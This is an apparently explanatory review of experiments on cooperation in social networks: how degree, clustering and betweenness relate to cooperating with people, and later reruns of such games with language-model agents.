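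The variances in the 2020 version imply that players in the same group typically differed from the average degree by about 1.7 neighbours in the slow version and 2.1 in the fast one. A player that far above the average has 54% higher odds of defecting in the slow version and 31% higher odds in the fast one. These differences are not negligible, but they are smaller than the effect of two more defectors among seven neighbours without uncertainty, which multiplies the odds by 3.8 and 2.8 respectively.

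The regressions on links had similar results. In the fast version, uncertainty reduced the odds of cutting a link with a poor cooperator by 61%. A large rise in betweenness reduced them by 17%, and one more neighbour made no detectable difference.

Who proposed a link also mattered. In the fast version, players had 53% higher odds of cutting a link with a middling cooperator if they had accepted the link than if they had proposed it. None of the three measures captures this, because they count a link the same whoever proposed it.

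### Why the coefficients are not estimates of cause

Gallo and colleagues make no claims about any of the 30 coefficients. They added the measures to check whether network position accounted for the effects of uncertainty, and it did not. When poor cooperators are defined as those who cooperated at most twice, the coefficient of uncertainty on cutting links in the fast version is −0.733 without the network measures and −0.720 with them. For proposals, it is 0.865 without and 0.966 with. They report that their other regression results also hold without the measures, and that the main findings are the same if closeness centrality replaces betweenness. *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which the team also used network measures as controls for link decisions.

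Controls can do this job well even if their own coefficients have no causal meaning. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) argues that researchers should consider ignoring these coefficients when interpreting results. The experimenters assigned uncertainty to groups at random, so its coefficient has a clear interpretation, but they did not assign degree, clustering or betweenness after the first round.

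A second problem would remain even if position were random. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes the common "Table 2 fallacy", in which a researcher treats every coefficient in a regression as the effect of its variable. A control that one coefficient needs may distort another. Suppose well-connected players lose track of their neighbours and so keep more links with defectors, who then provoke them to defect. This would be a real effect of degree, but controlling for the share of defecting neighbours would remove it from degree's coefficient. Leaving out that control would create a different problem, because an effect of degree might then be mistaken for an effect of defecting neighbours, or the reverse.

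The three measures overlap, and when overlapping measures enter one regression, each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its measure, not what they share. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses the same problem with income, education and similar measures of social standing. If people behave differently because they are generally well placed in the network, regressions with all three measures could miss much of the effect. A weak coefficient on betweenness therefore shows only that betweenness adds little to a prediction that already uses degree and clustering, and bridging positions could still matter.

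Gallo and colleagues draw one conclusion from betweenness itself, that uncertainty seems to make cooperators less central. In the fast version, players who had cooperated in the first round had an average betweenness of 0.051 without uncertainty and 0.041 with it (p = 0.059). But groups with uncertainty also had more links per player (6.7 instead of 6.2), which alone lowers average betweenness by about 0.005. So roughly half of the fall comes from the denser network rather than a change in who is central.

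### What players could not see

Players could count their neighbours but could not see the links between other players, so they could not work out their own clustering or betweenness.

Players therefore could not have deliberately exploited a bridging position, and others could not have spared a player because that player connected them, as voters in Amsterdam did with C. Nor could a player have decided to cooperate because their neighbours were linked and would all notice a defection.

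In the first few rounds of the slow version, players could infer that most of their neighbours were still linked to each other, because at most six of the 66 initial links could disappear each round. But players' betweenness differed according to which links were missing, and they could not tell which ones were.

An experiment could test whether knowing the network makes a difference by showing the full network to half of the groups and comparing the coefficients between the two halves. If people use a bridging position deliberately, betweenness should predict their choices better in the groups that can see the network.

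## Whether cooperation creates a central position: networks that people form themselves

In the 12-player groups, every difference in position came from players' own decisions about links, so the best-connected players may have been those whose past choices had kept or attracted neighbours. Several other experiments tracked how cooperators and defectors gain and lose links, and their results help us judge how far a central position results from cooperation.

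### How links record past choices

In a hypothetical group of 20 players, ten always cooperate and ten always defect. At the start, each pair has a 20% chance of being linked. After every round the computer picks some pairs at random, and one member of each pair decides whether the two should be linked. In this example, two cooperators end up linked 90% of the time when picked, and any other pair 30% of the time. The average number of neighbours then changes as follows.

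| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| After five updates, with 10% of pairs picked each time | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| After five updates, with 30% of pairs picked each time | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| In the long run | 11.1 | 5.7 |

No player in this example reacts to their position, yet an analyst who looked only at the sixth round would find that players with many neighbours cooperate far more than players with few. Cooperators also have higher clustering. In the long run, about 60% of the possible links among a cooperator's neighbours exist, compared with 46% among a defector's, because most of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators who have linked to each other. Cooperators' betweenness could be higher or lower than defectors', because higher degree tends to raise betweenness and higher clustering tends to lower it.

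### Cutting links with defectors

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment with groups of about 20 people. Jordan and colleagues, who later used its data to study how cooperation spreads, describe the design. Each group started with 20% of the possible links, placed at random, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another round. In one version the links never changed. In two others the computer picked 10% or 30% of the pairs after each round, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that person make or cut the link without the other's consent.

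Players mostly cut links with defectors and formed links with cooperators, but cooperation still fell over time when the computer picked 10% of pairs at each update, as it did on fixed networks and on networks that the computer reshuffled at random. Cooperation held steady, at around 60% of choices, only when the computer picked 30% of pairs, according to *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure with Unreliable Reputation* (2016). One reason may be that defectors faced little risk of losing links at the slower rate. Over the four updates in a game of average length, five rounds, the chance that the computer picked a given pair at least once was 34% at the slower rate and 76% at the faster one.

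Losing links also seems to have encouraged cooperation. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reports that players who had refused to cooperate were twice as willing to do so after others had excluded them. Since defection lowers a player's degree, the two effects work against each other, and degree and cooperation could be weakly correlated in a single round even if both effects are strong.

Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found that people broke links mainly with defectors and cooperated more when they could break links.

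The largest of these experiments, reported in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013), measured the resulting positions directly. It recruited 1,529 people for 90 networks, with an average of 17 players and 15 rounds. It used the same payoffs as Rand, Arbesman and Christakis but varied, from 0 to 100%, the share of pairs that the computer picked each round. By the last round, cooperators tended to have more neighbours than defectors and to be more central.

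However, when players could change links very often, some cooperators had a high degree because defectors pursued them, rather than as a reward for cooperating. A player picked by the computer could link to another without asking, and defectors used nearly all such chances to link to cooperators. Players who wanted to avoid defectors had to wait for a chance to cut the link. When the computer picked every pair in every round, defectors reattached faster than cooperators could cut them off, and some cooperators gave up and defected. Cooperation lasted best when the computer picked 70% of pairs.

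### When defectors keep their neighbours

Degree reflects people's past choices only if others exclude defectors. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found that whether people do this depends on how much a link is worth. Their 108 participants played 94 games of 12 rounds in groups of 24, with each player starting with five neighbours. Players saw everyone's last five choices. They could cut a link alone but needed the other player's agreement to form a new one.

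In most of the games, a cooperator earned 4 points from a cooperating neighbour and lost 1 to a defecting neighbour, while a defector earned 7 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. When players could change links at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed near the end. On fixed networks, it declined steadily.

Yet cooperators did little to punish defectors by refusing or cutting links. When players could change links every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals and rarely cut links with them, and only 10% of all link changes were cuts. Wang and colleagues explain this by the payoffs. Cutting off a defector saved a cooperator 1 point a round, while a new link with a cooperator brought 4, so a player with a limited number of changes gained more by adding a link with a cooperator.

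Cooperators did keep some distance from defectors, but partly because defectors rarely proposed links to them. Defectors proposed links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators. Shirado and colleagues saw the opposite. The need for consent probably explains the difference, since a rejected proposal used up one of the player's changes.

When players could make three or five changes a round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. All players in a complete network have the same position, so position could not distinguish cooperators from defectors at that point, even though many of the links had formed because of cooperation.

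The extra links also raised the reward for defecting. A player gains 3 points per cooperating neighbour by defecting, or up to 15 points with the original five neighbours and up to 69 with 23. Wang and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse partly to this growing temptation. Degree may therefore have affected behaviour after all, although the end of the game was approaching at the same time.

To test their explanation, the researchers changed two payoffs. A cooperator now lost 5 points to a defecting neighbour, and two linked defectors lost 1 each. This made cutting a link with a defector worth more than gaining a link with a cooperator, and the share of cuts among all link changes rose to 22%. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Towards the end, as defection began to spread, players cut links as fast as they could, and cooperators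 separated themselves from defectors.

The same defector could therefore finish one game with 23 neighbours and the other with very few. A person's number of neighbours is evidence of their past conduct only where a link with a defector reduces a player's payoff enough to be worth cutting, as it also did in the 12-player groups.

### What others know about a player's record

Cooperating can attract strangers only if they can find out about it. In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) varied what players could see. According to a University of Cambridge account, 364 people played in four versions, which differed in whether players saw the past actions of everyone or only of their neighbours, and in whether they saw all the links in the group. Cooperation was almost twice as high when players saw everyone's past actions. These groups also built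 dense, clustered networks whose hubs were highly cooperative.

The students in Aragón who were made hubs by chance were not detectably more cooperative than others, but hubs who had built their own position in Gallo and Yan's experiment were more cooperative. This is the pattern we would expect if cooperation attracts neighbours. If having many neighbours made people cooperate, both groups of hubs should have been more cooperative. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two games had different payoffs and the students in Aragón could not see the records of people they were not linked to.

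Cooperators formed a community when they could also see the whole network. Gallo and Yan found it with an algorithm that divides a network into communities with many links inside them and few between them. The algorithm uses only the links, so it does not force a community to consist of cooperators. In the version with both kinds of information, the largest community cooperated 37% more than the second largest (p = 0.025). No other version had a significant gap in this direction.

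People created much of this division by cutting links. Members of the largest community removed more links than members of the second largest (p = 0.018), who had more links removed by others (p = 0.002). PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* adds that the cooperators refused proposals to reconnect, and that each interaction inside their community was 23% more beneficial than one in the other.

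Researchers disagree about how much reputation matters. Nectunt's *Dynamic Networks & Reputation* concludes from a similar experiment that reputation is what fosters cooperation, and that cooperators' links last longer. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), with 2,675 participants, finds that reputation affects whom people choose as partners, but that the level of cooperation depends only on whether links can change.

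Cooperation may help people keep their neighbours even without a reputation, because those neighbours experience their choices directly. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) reports an experiment in which players learned nothing about the past of prospective partners, yet cooperative people still kept their links longer. Without public records, cooperation can therefore preserve degree, but it should do much less to attract new neighbours.

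### Links that wealth attracts

People also attract neighbours for reasons other than cooperation. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022) placed 1,080 people in 40 networks with an average of 27 players. Each player started with about four neighbours. In every round, players chose an amount from 0 to 50 units, in steps of ten, and gave that same amount to each neighbour. Players differed in wealth, and the researchers made a gift from a wealthy player worth more to the recipient than the same gift from a poor one.

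Players sought out wealthier partners and gave more to keep those links. Both tendencies increased inequality across the network. A wealthy person can therefore become a hub without being more generous than others, because they are more useful as a partner. Degree would then overstate how cooperative wealthy players are and understate how cooperative poor ones are.

The resulting networks also make it harder to tell whether position affects giving. Each player made one choice for all neighbours, so giving more to wealthy partners must mean giving more when one's neighbours are wealthy. If the wealthy attract links, they raise the giving of many neighbours. A player next to a rich hub could give a lot because of the hub's wealth, even if the player's own degree, clustering and betweenness had no effect.

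The effect of partner choice on earnings inequality is less clear. Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, reanalysed 33 experiments on cooperation and found more inequality on fixed networks than on networks whose players chose their partners. They suggest that players on fixed networks can keep exploiting cooperators who cannot leave. The 2017 experiment without reputations found instead that changeable links created inequality in favour of cooperative people. The two results are compatible if partner choice reduces inequality in groups where nearly everyone ends up cooperating and increases it where a lasting minority defects and loses its partners.

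### Friendships that came before the game

Outside the laboratory, people come to a game with relationships formed over years. Candia, Landaeta-Torres and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic reciprocity improves academic performance in public elementary school children*, studied 946 children, mostly aged 9 to 11, in 45 classes at Chilean public schools. The children named their friends in a survey. Each child also played a game once with every classmate, knowing who the classmate was. Both players started with ten tokens, and each token sent was worth two to the recipient. A pair who sent everything therefore ended with 20 each, while a pair who sent nothing kept ten each.

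Children sent the most tokens to mutual friends, fewer to classmates they had named as friends but who had not named them, fewer still to classmates who had named them but whom they had not named, and the fewest to classmates where neither had named the other. Friendship between two children thus predicted giving, but this does not mean that children with many friends are more generous in general.

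A child's number of friends can predict average giving even when all children follow the same rule. In an invented example, every child has 20 classmates and sends seven tokens to each friend and four to each classmate who is not a friend. A child with five friends then sends 4.75 tokens on average, and a child with ten friends sends 5.5. This could not happen in most of the laboratory games, because players had to treat all their neighbours alike.

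The study also shows that children who receive more cooperation do not necessarily give more. Children with above-median grades received 5.0 tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the others, but the two groups sent almost the same number (4.6 and 4.7). In a class network drawn from the tokens, as Candia and colleagues drew it, the children with better grades would look more central without having been more generous overall. They did distribute their tokens differently, giving less to classmates who were not their friends.

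Friendship may make children generous, but these results cannot rule out that earlier generosity created the friendships, since most of the children had shared a classroom for more than three years. The village survey in Karnataka has the same limitation. In its games without a third party, more central senders passed on less money, so the sign of the association also differs between settings.

### Telling the two directions apart

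First-round choices offer a simple test of whether position affects cooperation, because players make them before any link can change. In the networks of Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, a computer placed the initial links at random and players saw their number of neighbours before choosing, so any relationship between degree and first-round choices would be due to position or chance. Wang and colleagues started everyone with five neighbours, so degree could not explain differences in first-round choices. If first-round cooperators later had more neighbours, the cause would have to be something about those people or their choices.

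That test still cannot separate the effect of cooperating from the effect of the cooperator's personality. The 2017 experiment classified people as prosocial or egoistic before they entered a network. Prosocial people kept their links longer because they cooperated more often. Since the trait was measured first, this result supports the idea that personality affects behaviour, which then affects position. Changeable links raised cooperation only among prosocial people, so the prospect of keeping neighbours did not make egoists more cooperative.

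Many analyses predict a player's next choice from lagged position, meaning the player's position in an earlier round. The next choice cannot have affected that position, but earlier choices can have. Suppose half the players cooperate in 90% of rounds and the other half in 10%, and nobody reacts to position. Among players who have just defected, one in ten is a habitual cooperator, who will probably cooperate next time. These habitual cooperators are also likely to have many neighbours because they cooperated in the past. Lagged degree will therefore predict a return to cooperation even if the analyst controls for the last choice. Controlling for more of each player's past choices would reduce the problem.

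Changes in position are more informative. Jordan and colleagues estimated how defectors responded to gaining or losing neighbours, and the results differ between versions of the 2011 experiment. Where the computer picked 30% of pairs, losing one neighbour was associated with 28% higher odds of switching to cooperation, other things equal. On the fixed networks, it was associated with 65% lower odds.

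Players on a fixed network could not cut links, so their number of neighbours presumably changed only when someone left the online session. If so, defectors cooperated more after others rejected them and less after a neighbour merely left. Losing a neighbour lowers degree by one in both cases, which suggests that players responded to the rejection and not to their new position in the network. But probably few people lost neighbours through departures, and they may have been in unusual sessions, so the estimate for departures is the weaker one.

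Jordan and colleagues also found that defectors in the versions with faster changes were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. They suspect that these players wanted to attract new partners. People may thus cooperate to gain a position they do not yet have, and measures of their current or lagged position would not capture that motive.

Randomly assigning people to networks tests the reverse, whether position affects cooperation. The 2018 experiment assigned 2,675 people to clustered or random networks, which either stayed fixed or could change. Initial clustering predicted cooperation only in the fixed networks. Suri and Watts, by contrast, found no effect of clustering in 23 much smaller games, perhaps because their sample was too small to detect one. The result in the changeable networks suggests that once people can choose their neighbours, the clustering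 they start with soon stops mattering. Both results compare whole networks, so they do not show that the more clustered people within a network cooperate more.

The most direct approach is to observe the same people in different places. On average, the Indian farmers who stated their contributions for both positions in a star gave as much at its edge as at its centre. In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, Smith et al. (2018) followed people over time as they moved between camps. The strongest predictor of how much a person cooperated was the average cooperation of their current campmates. This does not fit the idea that cooperators are a fixed type who seek each other out, because such people would carry their level of cooperation with them. But people were not assigned to camps at random, and campmates share food, weather and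 recent events, which could make their choices similar even if they did not influence each other.

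## Language-model agents in the same network positions

Researchers have begun to rerun network experiments with language models in place of people. The model receives a written description of the game and recent events, and its reply counts as a player's choice. If every agent runs on the same model with the same instructions, differences in personality can't explain why two agents behave differently. But an agent's position can affect its choices only through the text it receives.

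### The Aragón experiment with agents as players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, put one agent in each position of the two networks on which 1,229 students had played, and gave the agents the same payoffs and information about neighbours as the students.

Each agent was told that it was a volunteer in a social experiment, that its neighbours were humans and that its goal was to maximise its own earnings. As in the original, the two choices were colours, which made the model less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. From the second round on, the agent received its own last choice and earnings and those of each neighbour, adjusted for degree as on the students' screens, but no record of earlier rounds. The supplement gives the payoff table only in the text for the first round, so agents may later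 have had to infer the payoffs from a single round's earnings.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that cooperation differed greatly between them. They chose llama4:16x17b because its results were closest to the students'. Its average cooperation on the lattice is therefore not an independent test of whether agents behave like people.

The table gives average individual cooperation rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

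| Network | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Hubs, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbours every round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Hubs, new neighbours every round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

With fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation fell early and then settled at similar levels on both networks, as the students' had. But the spread among agents was twice as large on the network with hubs as on the other, while the spread among students was about the same on both.

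### Whether the agents responded to degree

Some spread arises by chance. If every agent cooperated with the same probability p in each of T rounds, individual rates would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}} .$$

For the lattice, with p = 0.291 and 51 rounds, chance alone would give a spread of 0.064. The actual spread was 0.069, so the agents were almost interchangeable. For the network with hubs, chance would give 0.065, but the actual spread was 0.148, so the agents there must have differed in some lasting way. Their instructions were the same, so the remaining explanations are how many neighbours they had and how those particular neighbours behaved.

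The games with new neighbours every round help to separate these explanations, because only an agent's degree stayed the same from round to round. On the network with hubs, the spread in cooperation between agents was 0.089, compared with 0.062 expected by chance. On the lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, the spread was no larger than chance. Something connected with degree therefore probably affected how much agents cooperated, though most of the variation with fixed neighbours seems to come from who the neighbours were.

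The averages are consistent with this. With new neighbours every round, agents cooperated 12 percentage points more on the network with hubs than on the lattice, compared with 3 points for students. More than half of the positions on the network with hubs have only two neighbours. If agents cooperate more when they have fewer neighbours, that would explain both the higher average and the wider spread, but other patterns would also fit.

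Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not report cooperation by number of neighbours in the article or the supplement, so the size and direction of any effect of degree are unknown. They could estimate the effect from data they already have. They ran the game with fixed neighbours 20 times on each network, which gives about 340 observations of agents with ten or more neighbours, compared with 17 such students in the original experiment.

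### How the agents responded to their neighbours

The agents' averages were similar to the students', but the agents followed a different rule. Students on the lattice who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas agents in the same situation were more likely to. The agents' responses were also nonlinear and often steeper than the students'.

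Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured the typical gap between the two sets of cooperation rates. On the lattice it was 40 percentage points after cooperation and 24 after defection. On the network with hubs it was 36 and 18 points.

Students on the lattice also repeated their last choice more often than agents did, 64.0% of the time compared with 57.9%. Because cooperation declined only slowly, switches to defection must have been about as common as switches to cooperation, so each made up about half of all switches. The chance of cooperating after each choice follows from this.

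| Lattice, fixed neighbours | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 51% | 28% |
| Agents | 28% | 30% |

On average, an agent's last choice made almost no difference to its next one. Students either stuck with their choices or differed from one another in lasting ways, but the agents on the lattice did neither.

The researchers also replaced some agents with players who chose at random, since some students may have done so. With 20% random players, the gap between the simulation and the students after cooperation on the lattice fell from 40 to 26 points. It kept falling as they added more, reaching 4 points at 90%. The match improved as the model made fewer of the decisions, which suggests that the model is a poor substitute for people.

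### Agents with personalities

In *NetworkGames*, Xuan Qiu gave 50 agents personalities from the 16 Myers-Briggs types and ran them on the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B. They played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for at least 20 rounds. Unlike the students, the agents chose separately for each neighbour, so they could punish one defector without hurting anyone else. The prompt described the agent's and the neighbour's personality types, the history between the two, and the share of the agent's neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

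| Network | Average degree | Average clustering | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (everyone has four neighbours) | 4.0 | 0.090 | 0.478 |
| Small world, 10% of links rewired | 4.0 | 0.343 | 0.456 |
| Small world, 50% of links rewired | 4.0 | 0.138 | 0.367 |
| Network with hubs | 3.84 | 0.261 | 0.420 |

The regular network had the lowest clustering of the four, about what links placed at random would produce and far below the 0.5 of a ring where each node has four neighbours. Its lead therefore isn't evidence that clustering helps, although Qiu attributes it to high clustering, which is supposed to protect groups of cooperators.

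The order of the first three networks seems to be real. It was the same with two other random seeds, with 100 and 300 agents, and with two other models, although the differences were sometimes tiny. Rewiring may produce this order by making the number of neighbours more unequal, but Qiu did not test this. Changing the seed affected cooperation more than changing the network did, with cooperation on the regular network ranging from 0.478 to 0.646 across seeds.

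Qiu then assigned a personality to the five best-connected agents on the network with hubs. Cooperation was 67.5% when these agents had a warm, sociable type and 28.0% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one, compared with 43.8% when personalities were random. Some of this gap arises because the hubs' own choices affect a large share of the links. Neighbours could also see a hub's personality type and respond to it. To show that the hubs' position mattered, Qiu would have had to give the same personalities to five poorly connected agents and compare the results.

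*NetworkGames* reports cooperation only for whole networks. It does not compare agents within a network by degree, clustering or betweenness.

### Other networks of agents

Three further studies vary a network of agents or let agents build one, and they too report results only for whole groups.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played 16 rounds on a network whose links could change. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10. Two agents ran on each of four models, and the table gives their cooperation rates.

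| Starting network | Average neighbours at the start | Gemma3 | Phi3 | Llama3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small world | 6.25 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Hubs | 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The researchers attribute the higher cooperation in the random network to its structure. But that network also had the fewest links, and in this game each link makes cooperation more expensive. An agent that could not afford to pay for all its neighbours had to defect. The results for Gemma3 and Phi3 are consistent with agents cooperating less when they have many neighbours, but they do not separate the effect of the number of links from that of their arrangement.

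When all eight agents ran on the same model, agents on cooperative models ended up with more neighbours and higher clustering, while both measures fell for agents on Gemma3. Cooperation shaped the network, as it did in the experiments with people.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each contributed token returned half a token to every agent, regardless of the network, and the links determined only who could see whose past contributions. The researchers report the group's earnings, which imply the following shares of tokens contributed, with earlier rounds weighted slightly more.

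| Who could watch whom | Share contributed |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches anyone | 66% |
| Hubs (40 links) | 61% |
| Equal numbers of links (40 links) | 60% |
| Well mixed (40 links) | 53% |
| Two groups joined by a bridge (40 links) | 35% |
| Everyone watches everyone | 29% |

Seeing more of each other made these agents less generous. An agent gave about 0.38 tokens more in its next contribution for each extra token that the agents it watched had given on average. The contributions of agents it did not watch had almost no effect.

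Among the four networks with 40 links, the one made of two groups had the highest clustering (0.86), yet its agents contributed the least, contrary to the argument that clustered neighbours reinforce each other's cooperation. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each group copied its own low contributions, but copying alone can't explain the gap. In both this network and the one where every agent had the same number of links, each agent watched about as many others as the rest did, so simply averaging the contributions they saw would leave the overall average unchanged, as in Suri and Watts's networks. The agents must have responded unevenly, for example more strongly to low contributions than to high ones.

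Ilami and Heydari do not compare the agents on the bridge with the others in their groups, or hubs with the agents around them, so the effect of betweenness on an agent's own contributions is unknown. The four networks also differ in several properties, and the researchers decline to attribute the results to any single one.

In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effort game in which each player's equilibrium effort depends on Bonacich centrality. Agents chose their links and then their efforts, and the researchers scored how close the efforts came to the optimum for the resulting network, where 1 is a perfect match. With identical agents and three simulations per model, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.97, OpenAI's o3 0.90, GPT-4o 0.25 and GPT-4o-mini 0. Some models can evidently work out what their links are worth, but the scores do not show whether they do so equally well in central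 and peripheral positions.

None of these studies includes costly punishment, but experiments without a network suggest that agents punish differently from people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in four-player public goods games punished those who had contributed more, and the punishment they received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they gave in the next (correlations from −0.13 to 0.12). *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that models spent money to punish unfair splits more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost. If agents never retaliate, a central position cannot give punishers the protection from retaliation that Breza and colleagues think it gives them in villages.

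### What can make position matter for an agent

The clearest evidence comes from *NetworkGames*, which removed the sentence in the prompt that gave the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% on all four networks, and the differences between the networks disappeared. Without that sentence, each agent was playing separate two-person games, and nothing it read depended on the rest of its neighbourhood.

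Degree can influence an agent more easily than clustering or betweenness. In the rerun of the Aragón experiment, the instructions stated the number of neighbours and each neighbour added a line to the prompt, so an agent with 16 neighbours read eight times as many lines about others as an agent with two. The prompt did not mention clustering or betweenness, which could affect an agent only through its neighbours' behaviour, as with the students.

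When payoffs are summed over neighbours, each extra neighbour raises the amounts at stake but not the ratio between them, so the dilemma stays the same. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling changes how much agents cooperate. Degree might therefore also affect behaviour just because agents with more neighbours face larger numbers.

The amount of history in the prompt determines which kinds of reciprocity are possible. Students could remember earlier rounds, but agents in the Aragón rerun saw only the last one, so they could not tell a neighbour who had defected once from one who always defected.

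A finding about people may not hold for agents, or vice versa, even when both receive the same information. The choice of model can change cooperation more than any network in these studies did. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation in public goods games without communication ranged from 0% for Qwen to 100% for Claude. All five open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated at different rates from people over 100 rounds.

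Prompt wording also affects cooperation. Fardnia and colleagues found cooperation rates of 65% with neutral instructions, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when they were told to maximise society's. Across the three starting networks, overall cooperation in the mixed groups varied only from 66% to 76%. An effect of position measured with one model and one prompt could easily disappear or reverse with a different model or prompt, and most of these studies used small open-weight models that are much weaker than the best current systems.
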